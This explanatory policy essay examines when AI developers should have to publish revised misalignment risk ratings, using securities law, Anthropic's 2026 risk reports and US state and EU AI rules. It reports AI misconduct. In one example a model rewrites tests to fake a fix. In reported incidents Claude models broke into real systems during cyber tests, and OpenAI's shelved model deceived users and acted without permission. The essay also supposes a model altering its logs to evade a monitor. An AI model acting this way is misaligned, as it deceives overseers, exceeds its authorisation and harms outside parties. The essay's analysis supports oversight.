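# When a change in an AI developer's misalignment assessment should trigger mandatory disclosure

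## Misalignment assessments and securities disclosure: the background

A misalignment assessment is an AI developer's reasoned judgement of how likely its models are to cause serious harm through misalignment. It often ends in a rating such as "very low". A model is misaligned when it pursues goals or takes actions that its developer did not intend and would not approve. The assessments that matter most come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Statutes define these companies by computing power and revenue. They publish their assessments and revise them, sometimes before any harm has occurred.

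Whether a developer should have to publish a revised misalignment assessment, and how soon, is a new question in AI policy. A similar question has arisen since the 1930s in securities law, the rules on selling and trading shares and bonds. When a company has described its prospects to investors and then learns something new, it has to decide whether it must give them an update. US law has especially detailed answers, which makes it an obvious place to look for a rule about AI risk.

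### Misalignment and dangerous capabilities

A programmer asks a model to repair a faulty program until it passes its tests. The model rewrites the tests so that the faulty program passes, then reports that the job is done. This is misalignment on a small scale, because the developer wanted the model to repair software and it faked the repair instead. The same tendency could do serious harm in a model with more autonomy or responsibility, such as one that works for days inside a company's computer systems or helps check the safety of its own successor.

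In a dangerous-capability assessment, a developer judges whether a model has abilities that someone could use to cause grave harm, such as the ability to give serious help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research. For example, a model might help a person with little laboratory experience grow a dangerous virus by explaining each step and working out why the last attempt failed. This could end badly even if the model had no aims of its own, because the harmful aim is the user's.

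In practice the two judgements depend on each other. A model that tends to evade its overseers can do little damage if it lacks the skill, so a developer that finds its latest model much better at breaking into computers has reason to reopen the misalignment assessment too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, named both kinds of risk in its 2026 share prospectus. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) quotes the relevant passages.

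### How a developer arrives at a rating

Most of the evidence comes from tests. Staff put the model into constructed situations and record what it does. For example, they give it an impossible task to see whether it cheats, or leave it a way to switch off its monitoring software. To test for dangerous capabilities, they set practical problems in virology or hacking, and sometimes compare how far people get with and without the model's help. These tests are limited because a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested, and because testers can only try the situations they think of.

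Evidence from use fills some of that gap. Developers use monitors, often other AI models, to check records of what a model does for customers and for the company's own staff, and people then review the episodes the monitors flag. Real work creates conditions that no tester devised, but when a monitor misses an episode, there is no record of the miss.

The developer then takes into account its safeguards, meaning whatever would prevent or limit harm if a model misbehaved or a user asked for something dangerous. These include filters that block certain answers, limits on which computer systems a model can reach, human approval for risky steps, and security against theft of the model.

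None of this yields a probability of catastrophe directly, since there is no record of past catastrophes to count. The developer has to argue its way there, usually by describing a path to harm and asking how likely each step is. For a model to sabotage safety research inside the company, it would have to attempt the sabotage, have the skill to carry it out, and get past the safeguards. In symbols:

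P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(skill, given an attempt) × P(safeguards fail, given both)

With invented figures of 1 in 100, 1 in 10 and 1 in 10, the risk along this path is 1 in 10,000. Suppose the staff then discover that their monitor would miss half of such attempts rather than a tenth. The estimate rises to 1 in 2,000. The model has not changed and nobody has been harmed, but the developer now has good reason to think the risk is five times as high.

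Deciding whether the published rating should also change is harder. A rating in words may have no numerical boundary, so two careful people could disagree about whether 1 in 2,000 still counts as "very low". The steps may also fail together, because a model skilled enough to do the damage may be skilled enough to hide it. The safeguards' record against weaker models is therefore a poor guide to the last figure. A rating is an opinion based on evidence, and someone at the company has to decide when that opinion has changed.

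### Where assessments appear

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card (some companies call it a "model card"), a long document describing the tests it ran, the results and the safeguards. Each card covers one model at the time of its release, so the developer has no particular need to say in the next model's card that its view of the earlier model has changed.

A risk report is a developer's periodic assessment of the risks of all its relevant models together, which can include models that only its own staff use. Each report has a coverage date, up to which the developer claims the report is complete. Anything the developer learns later goes in the next report, unless the developer publishes an off-cycle update, which is a risk analysis released between periodic reports because a stated event has occurred.

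Company safety frameworks contain rules for making assessments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each set out which risks the company looks for, what level of risk calls for stronger safeguards, and who decides. The assessment of how risky a given model is appears in the system card or the risk report. But a framework can define what a rating means, so a company that rewrites its framework can change the meaning of "low" without changing any assessment.

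The developer can change its assessment at any time, but it updates the published version only on release days and reporting dates. How much this matters depends on how long the gap lasts and what people do in the meantime while relying on the old document.

### Why securities law requires disclosure

A company's managers know more about it than the people who buy its shares, who may not learn of a failed product test or a letter from a regulator unless managers choose to disclose it. Buyers who cannot tell sound companies from weak ones will offer a price based on the average. Owners of sound companies then have reason to keep their shares off the market, which lowers the average and leads buyers to reduce their offers again. The economist George Akerlof described this spiral in 1970, using the example of used cars. Mandatory disclosure counters it by requiring sound and weak companies to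 publish the same kinds of facts, with penalties for lying. It also counters the temptation to announce good news at once and withhold bad news.

Similarly, a frontier AI developer runs the tests and reads the usage records, and everyone else depends on what it publishes. But most of the people at risk are not its shareholders, which is why Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues for a second kind of prospectus.

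Under US securities law, a company may sell very risky shares as long as it describes the risks honestly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces that law, does not decide whether a share is a good investment. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved the shares, and that it is a crime to claim otherwise. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to disclose a change in its misalignment assessment, but would not by itself stop the developer from training or releasing anything.

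Securities law requires companies to disclose information in several documents. A prospectus, which a company gives investors when it first offers them securities, includes risk factors, which are warnings about things that could harm the company or its investors. The annual report, on Form 10-K, updates the account of the company's business, finances and risks. Quarterly reports, on Form 10-Q, give shorter updates in between. A current report, on Form 8-K, is due within days of certain listed events, such as a bankruptcy or a change of auditor. The law also bans misleading statements, most famously through the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which forbids false statements of material fact and half-truths, which mislead because of what they leave out. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

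US companies have no general duty to publish every material fact as soon as they learn of it, whereas European law generally requires listed companies to publish inside information promptly. A US company may often stay silent until a report is due, an event specified in the rules occurs, or its earlier statements would be misleading without further information. Whether and when it must disclose therefore depends largely on the trigger, the event or judgement that starts a legal duty to disclose.

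### Which developers were listed companies in December 2026

The reporting duties fall mainly on companies whose shares trade on a public exchange. Anthropic became one on 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading on Nasdaq under the ticker ANT. Anthropic (2026) had announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, which lets the SEC comment before the public sees the document. It released the public version on 26 October, without giving a share price.

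Anthropic had expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The offering instead sold 980 million at $83, for a total of $81.34 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Anthropic prices 980 million IPO shares at USD 83*. Anthropic itself sold 956.35 million of them, worth about $79.4 billion before underwriters' fees, and existing holders sold the rest. The price valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, and the shares opened 34% higher, at $111.50. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes the initial public offering as the largest in history, a record based on initial proceeds. SpaceX initially raised $75 billion in its June offering, but the total was $85.7 billion after its underwriters used their option on extra shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).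 Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its offering for retail investors, as Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, so some members of the general public now rely on its securities filings as shareholders.

Anthropic's ordinary shareholders have little voting power. Anthropic said in its registration statement that a company belonging to its co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and that a trust whose members have no financial stake would generally choose a majority of the directors. Ordinary shareholders can buy, hold or sell, and they rely mostly on good information for protection. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by its conduct and against its stated purpose, the responsible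 development of advanced AI. This status is unusual among large listed companies, but it does not make Anthropic's securities filings reports to the public at large.

Alphabet (the parent of Google DeepMind), Meta and Microsoft have been publicly traded for many years, and frontier AI is one of several businesses at each. SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, went public in June 2026. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the AI segment brought in $7.56 billion of the company's $14.6 billion in third-quarter revenue, though the segment's figure includes rent that Anthropic and Google pay for computing capacity.

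OpenAI was still private, though it had sent the SEC confidential preliminary IPO papers in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out an offering in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" given everything happening with safety. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, wondered whether it was easier to talk about future fears than present concerns. By 1 December the likely date was the first half of 2027, and OpenAI was meanwhile seeking up to $20 billion from investors, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). A private company generally does not have to file public annual, quarterly or current reports, but it must not mislead the investors who buy its shares, because Rule 10b-5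 also covers private sales.

Chinese developers are also split between listed and private companies. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu have been listed for years, and the younger firms Zhipu and MiniMax joined the Hong Kong exchange in January 2026. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, was aiming in October for a Hong Kong listing in early 2027, while DeepSeek was raising more private money, according to Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026). In July, China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China’s AI IPO Rush* (2026) reported that DeepSeek was targeting a listing on Shanghai's STAR market in the second quarter of 2027 at the earliest. US reporting duties apply to Chinese companies mainly where their securities trade in the United States, and US law has long set lighter reporting rules for foreign companies.

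### The question

A developer might rate the risk from misalignment "very low" in a risk report, then find two months later that a monitor it relied on misses much of what it should catch. After some debate, its staff might revise their assessment to "low". If no model had done any damage and no customer had complained, a duty to report accidents would not apply, and the next risk report could be months away. Ratings do change, as one developer's did in August 2026. A listed developer, a private one and a foreign one could each make the same revision but have different duties to disclose it.

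An AI developer may change its assessment of a risk before anything has gone wrong, leaving the public with only the old assessment. When, if ever, should the law require the developer to publish the new one?

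## What counts as a change in an assessment

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic raised its published rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Since the previous rating in February, it had trained stronger models, discovered past incidents and redefined part of what it was rating. A disclosure rule has to specify which of these developments count as a change in the assessment.

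### How "very low" became "low"

The rating had been steady for months. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used nearly the same words in February 2026, both in a report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and in its February *Risk Report* (2026), the first periodic risk report under the current version of its safety policy.

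On 7 April Anthropic published an off-cycle update on Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that it was offering to selected customers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic then released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, for trusted partners. In the June system card for both models, Anthropic wrote that its overall assessment of alignment risk "remains that risk is low".

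The next risk report had a coverage date of 15 July. On 30 July, before publishing it, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces them to a misconfiguration that left the models connected to the open internet, although their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access. Staff found the incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. Members of Congress complained in a letter of 10 August (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026) that Anthropic had not released the relevant logs and that significant questions remained open. The risk report with the higher rating came out four days later.

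In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asked whether the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic found a fourth in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and disclosed it on 9 September. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and happened in January 2026, before Anthropic rated the risk from that model "very low" in February. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

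Anthropic attributed the new rating to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company added that its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The article concluded that Anthropic was responding to uncertainty and not to new evidence. That seems too generous, because the incidents were new evidence about what the models would do and about how long Anthropic could take to notice. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic found these incidents only in a retrospective search prompted by events at OpenAI, even though it argues that it would probably have seen signs of serious misalignment.

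The decision was not unanimous. Anthropic had its Mythos 5 model review a draft of the misalignment section, with access to internal documents and staff messages, and published the review. According to the review, the increase "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

### What the rating measures

Anthropic gives a rough figure for how serious an outcome would have to be. In February and April, it said it was prioritizing scenarios in which a model's actions could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, for example from 2% to at least 3%.

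The terms "very low" and "low" are not defined by any such figure. As thezvi notes, no strict definition seems to separate "very low" from "low" or "medium". An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the August change means that the estimated risk doubled, that it rose tenfold, or that the central estimate stayed the same while the margin of error widened.

Elsewhere in the August report, Anthropic did use numbers to estimate the chances that a group would try to develop a new kind of biological weapon, succeed and then use it. According to thezvi, the overall estimates ranged from about 1 in 50 to 1 in 20,000 per decade. A 400-fold range is not very precise, but it would let readers see whether a later estimate had changed.

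For misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August breaks the risk into types and treats the total as a sum. Each type contributes:

P(this type of misalignment occurs) × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The formula covers three kinds of misalignment: known misalignment, possible unknown misalignment that is pervasive (appearing across many situations), and possible unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. Anthropic estimates the terms in words rather than numbers. For instance, it considers severe, unknown, pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and thinks its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit the damage from it. Nobody can multiply these phrases together, so the formula does not produce the final rating.

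thezvi also found what looks like an inconsistency. Anthropic assesses separately the risk that somebody will deliberately engineer a misaligned model, and rates it "low". A total cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall risk should have been at least "low" even without the cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic could reply that it uses the words loosely, and there is some support for this. In February it wrote that risks were "low" for each of its main threats, directly below a table that rated two of them "very low but not negligible" and another "very low". The June system card may have been equally loose. But if "low" sometimes includes "very low", a rule that depends on the published word needs to say which document and which sentence it means.

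The August rating also covers fewer kinds of failure than the February one, and it applies to more capable models. The February threat included innocent mistakes by a model in a high-stakes situation, but Anthropic excluded "honest mistakes" in April and again in August.

### Risk, evidence, method and scale

A published assessment can change for at least four reasons, and more than one may apply at once.

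The risk itself changes when the developer trains a more capable model, gives a model more access, or adds or removes a safeguard. The evidence changes when the developer learns something about an existing situation, as in the earlier example of the faulty monitor. The method changes when staff weigh the same evidence differently or build the argument another way. The scale changes when the developer redefines the rating or the threshold a model has to cross.

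Anthropic rewrote one threshold in its policy between its two risk reports. The old threshold concerned AI that could "significantly help" certain attackers make new kinds of biological or chemical weapon. The new one concerns AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In February Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups with such weapons. In August it wrote that its models might give the relevant attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold, The Next Web reports. Its assessment of its models' capabilities had become more worrying, and the models remained below the threshold partly because the threshold had changed. The new wording may well describe the danger better. thezvi accepts expert substitution as a reasonable main scenario, though he worries about looking only at that one. Either way, a reader who checked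 only whether a model had crossed the threshold would have missed the change in Anthropic's assessment.

Six cases from 2026 can serve as tests for a disclosure rule. They differ in what changed and in how the news came out.

| Kind of change | Case | How the public learned | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rating moves | Misalignment at Anthropic, February to August | Anthropic's risk report, 14 August | Mainly the evidence and the allowance for uncertainty |
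| The rating stays but the argument changes | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's off-cycle update, 7 April | The risk, the evidence and the method |
| Confidence falls | Automated research at Anthropic | Anthropic's risk report, 14 August | The quality of the evidence |
| An earlier statement proves wrong | Biological-weapon filters for contractors | Anthropic's risk report, 14 August | Evidence about a past risk |
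| A stronger model exists but is unreleased | Anthropic's Model 2 | Anthropic's risk report, 14 August | The risk inside the company |
| A developer shelves a model | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | The Wall Street Journal and OpenAI, 28 September | Evidence about a model without a published rating |

In the first case, the public learned the main facts 15 days before it learned the new rating, so anyone following the news could already suspect that "very low" was out of date. Outsiders had less information in the other cases.

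### The same rating with a different argument

The April rating for Mythos Preview still contained the words "very low", but Anthropic supported it with a different argument. In February it had relied on its experience with earlier models, tests of Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour, and the view that the model was not skilled enough to undermine those tests. It had also cited the model's limited ability to carry out long software tasks. In April it reorganised the case around whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether an attempt would get past the company's monitoring and security.

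Anthropic had argued that earlier models showed no sign of dangerous goals and that a similar successor probably had none either. It gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview, which was a bigger jump in ability than previous releases had been. It described the model as its best-aligned release so far, but also as far more capable and used with more autonomy than any predecessor. Anthropic had also found errors in its training, monitoring, testing and security. It did not think they posed significant risks at this level of ability, but it said the same rigour would be insufficient for stronger models.

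Anthropic added "but higher than for previous models" to its rating. Without those words, the label would not have shown the increase. Three days later, Anthropic published a corrected version of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). Among other things, it clarified that Anthropic's adversarial testing had covered one key component of a monitoring system, not the whole system. This made one piece of evidence look weaker, but the rating did not change.

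Anthropic's staff knew about the model's abilities before April because they used it before any customer did. The public learned of the changed argument from Anthropic when the model came out.

Outside reviewers may also show that an argument does not support its rating. In February Anthropic assessed the catastrophic risk from automated research, in which AI would take over scientific and technical research and speed it up dangerously, and rated it "very low". On 8 May METR (2026) agreed with the rating but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish it.

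Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for its models. The key question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. As METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out, even if all 16 had chosen "unlikely", the probability could have been anywhere from zero to 50%. Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

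METR accepted the "very low" rating largely because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR had sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, so the company knew of the objections more than six weeks before the public did. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but did not use it.

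### Confidence falls when tests stop working

A test saturates when models score so highly that it can no longer measure the difference between a new model and a less capable predecessor. A developer that relied on low scores as evidence that its models were safe then loses that evidence, though it has not necessarily found any new danger.

By August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", up from "very low" in the February table. It was also less confident than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes this passage, which concerns an internal model. The news coverage, however, concentrated on misalignment.

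In another test, Anthropic asked models to identify the underlying cause of problems its own staff had already solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview could already handle reliably. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and the internal model scored 62.8%. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%, so the results suggest that all three models fell short of that ability. But the test may not track overall ability very closely, because Mythos 5 scored lower than the older Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as its most capable model at release.

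The company also reported that Claude was writing a large majority of the code it merged into its products. It said this made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, which was roughly the early-warning threshold in its policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

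This kind of change is hard to date. Scores approach the top of a test over several model generations, and staff may disagree about when the test stopped being useful. Anthropic said publicly on 14 August that it had less confidence, but its confidence had probably fallen gradually.

### An earlier statement proves wrong

Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers for training. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, The Next Web reports. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the recording of suspicious conversations, so none reached the usual review process.

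Outside vendors had vetted these contractors. Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors lacked screening that could stop even the less well-resourced attackers it worries about. An attacker could probably have gained access by getting hired.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate safety testing, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had harmful as well as legitimate uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but that similar problems it did not know about were now more likely.

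Anthropic's February risk report listed real-time filters among the company's main protections and rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon "very low but not negligible". It did not consider the contractor platforms. In August, Anthropic revised the rating upward, saying the risk in February had been "low".

Whatever risk the gap created began in May 2025 and ended when Anthropic closed the gap in April 2026. The published assessment was too favourable while the gap was open, and it became less favourable only four months after the fix. By then a customer or government official could do nothing about the gap. The correction still mattered to anyone deciding how far to trust Anthropic's other assurances, because the company had issued a rating without knowing that one of its main safeguards was off for tens of thousands of people.

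The news came from Anthropic's own report, and most coverage that day led with the misalignment rating. Anthropic said it disclosed such failures partly so other developers would check for the same gap.

### A stronger model stays inside the company

The August report also revealed an unreleased model that Anthropic called Model 2. The company described it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks, though a smaller step than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, and told Axios that it was one of the exploratory versions the company routinely trains without intending to release.

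Staff were nevertheless using Model 2 heavily for coding, generating data and work it does with some independence. Several of the dangers in Anthropic's misalignment assessment, such as sabotage of safety research, would arise from this kind of internal use. Anthropic had reviewed the model before using it widely and had first tried it in settings with better controls. But the review was much shorter than the one before a public release, and the model had not gone through the full set of tests.

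It is not clear how much stronger Model 2 was. It scored about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general ability index, with wide error bars. thezvi estimates that gap at roughly a month of progress, but he suspects the index understates the model's ability, because its lead was much larger on the test built from Anthropic's own research problems. He thinks there could be good reasons not to release the model, since it might be specialised for internal work or too dangerous.

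Anthropic knew about Model 2 by the 15 July coverage date at the latest, but the public did not learn about it until 14 August. Before then, outsiders could not have known that the latest published assessment left out one of the most capable models Anthropic was using. Anthropic would have published a system card if it had released the model, but without a release, they had no reason to expect a document about it.

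### A developer shelves a model

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the release because of concerns its researchers raised during internal testing. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, says the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, and was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

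Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The public therefore heard from a newspaper and from the company at about the same time, only days or weeks before the planned launch.

The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra kept a poorly behaved model away from OpenAI's customers, which probably lowered the risk. The test results were still bad news about how well OpenAI's methods were working. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but it was less reliable. OpenAI expected its future models to be even more capable.

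The company had no system card for GPT-6.1 Astra, so a duty to revise published assessments would not clearly apply to that model. Cancelling a release also does not settle whether staff may keep using the model internally, as Anthropic's staff were doing with Model 2.

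## What AI laws and company policies already require

A large AI developer already has to report when it releases a model, when certain incidents happen, when it rewrites its safety framework, and at set intervals. It has far fewer duties when the only change is that it now thinks worse of a model it has already assessed. The European Union's Code of Practice addresses that change most directly, but the developer sends its update to a regulator and may not have to publish it.

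California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with much the same wording. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on the same day. The governor of Illinois signed it on 6 July, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers will not need a published framework or an audit there until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

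All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Automated research is not on the list, so a developer could become much more worried about it, as Anthropic did in 2026, without necessarily changing its view of any catastrophic risk as the states define it.

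In Europe, the AI Act sets the binding duties. Developers can meet them by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI or in other ways (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the Code, but Meta declined.

### Releases

Under the state laws, a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report covers matters such as intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments for that model, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

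The California State Assembly's committee analysis of SB 53 notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Developers must explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, but they don't have to give a rating such as "very low", or define the rating if they give one.

Under these laws, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use. Claude Mythos Preview went only to selected customers in April 2026, but this still counted as deployment, so SB 53 required Anthropic to summarise its assessment of the new model. Anthropic also explained how its argument had changed since February, which the law did not require.

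The definition excludes access that a developer gives a third party mainly to develop or evaluate the model. This exclusion probably covers the contractors who rated Claude's answers for training, so the missing biological-weapon filters on their platforms did not require a transparency report. A model that only the company's own staff use, or that the company cancels before launch, does not need one either.

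The European Code also requires a developer to give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, a Safety and Security Model Report before placing a model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The report sets out the systemic risks the developer has identified, how it analysed them and what it has done about them. Systemic risk is the AI Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

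Company policies also mostly tie disclosure to deployment. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to publish its test results and its reasons for going ahead when it makes a major deployment. It made no such promise about models it decides not to deploy, so the framework did not call for a public account of GPT-6.1 Astra. Google DeepMind likewise publishes model cards when it launches models. In early 2026, Williams and Freund wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic was the only frontier company publishing structured explanations of its decisions to proceed, which it did through its risk reports.

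### Incidents

Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. In New York and Illinois, the deadline is 72 hours after the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In all three states, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

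Most of the definition requires actual harm. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury. It also covers one kind of incident that need not hurt anyone, in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

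This is the closest that US law comes to a reporting rule for misalignment. If a model working on a company's code alters its own activity log so that a monitor will not flag it, and this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, the company has to report it within days. The company has no incident to report if staff discover that the monitor cannot detect altered logs but find no model that has taken advantage of this, even though their estimate of the risk may rise by just as much.

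Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents probably fell outside the definition, because they caused no known deaths or injuries and Anthropic said it had found no attempt at concealment. OpenAI's shelved model had deceived users about its work, which is different from deceiving OpenAI to escape its monitoring.

The European Code's list is broader. A signatory must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of becoming aware of it, and serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment within 15 days, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, according to BCLP. Claude's break-ins come closer to a serious cybersecurity breach, though their seriousness is debatable.

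The public sees little of this. The three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and will instead produce yearly reports with anonymised, combined information. California's reports begin in 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. New York's can also include anything else its new AI office considers relevant to frontier model safety.

### Changes to the framework

All three state laws require a large developer to publish any material modification to its safety framework within 30 days, with a justification. The rule covers cases where a company redefines the scale it uses for its assessments without changing the assessments.

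In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapon, with a one-line explanation that the new version would "better track the threat model of concern". In July, it changed its threshold for automated research. Under the new version, AI progress that held steady overall but would have been dramatically slower without AI tools does not cross the threshold, because other factors might go on cancelling out the acceleration from AI. Both changes appear in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

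However, the 30-day rule may not apply to the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary. Anthropic meets its legal obligations through what Williams and Freund call a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. A change to the voluntary policy starts the legal deadline only if Anthropic also changes the compliance framework. As written, the voluntary commitment is stricter, because Anthropic promises to publish each new version of the policy on or before the day it takes effect, with a record of what changed.

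Similarly, OpenAI said in its 2025 framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but that it would publicly acknowledge doing so.

The separation between voluntary and legal frameworks also affects enforcement. The state laws require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and in New York and Illinois the penalty for failing to do so can be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a developer promised to publish every worsened rating within a month, a state attorney general could enforce that promise under these laws if it were in the developer's legal framework, but not if it were only in a voluntary policy.

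### Reports due by the calendar

Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. New York and Illinois have adopted the same duty. The developer can propose a different schedule. California requires only that the schedule be reasonable and communicated in writing, but New York and Illinois must agree to it.

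These summaries are the main way governments learn about a model that never leaves the company. If Anthropic assessed Model 2 for catastrophic risk in the spring or early summer of 2026, a summary could have reached California before the public heard of the model on 14 August. Outsiders cannot check whether one did, because the summaries are exempt from public-records requests and the state must restrict them to people with a specific need to know. The duty also covers only assessments the developer makes, so a company that uses a model internally after a short review may send only a short summary.

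Williams and Freund think the information in Anthropic's risk reports is broadly consistent with what companies are expected to give California each quarter and to give the AI Office in their Model Reports. If so, several governments may hold equivalent reports on OpenAI or Google that the public cannot read.

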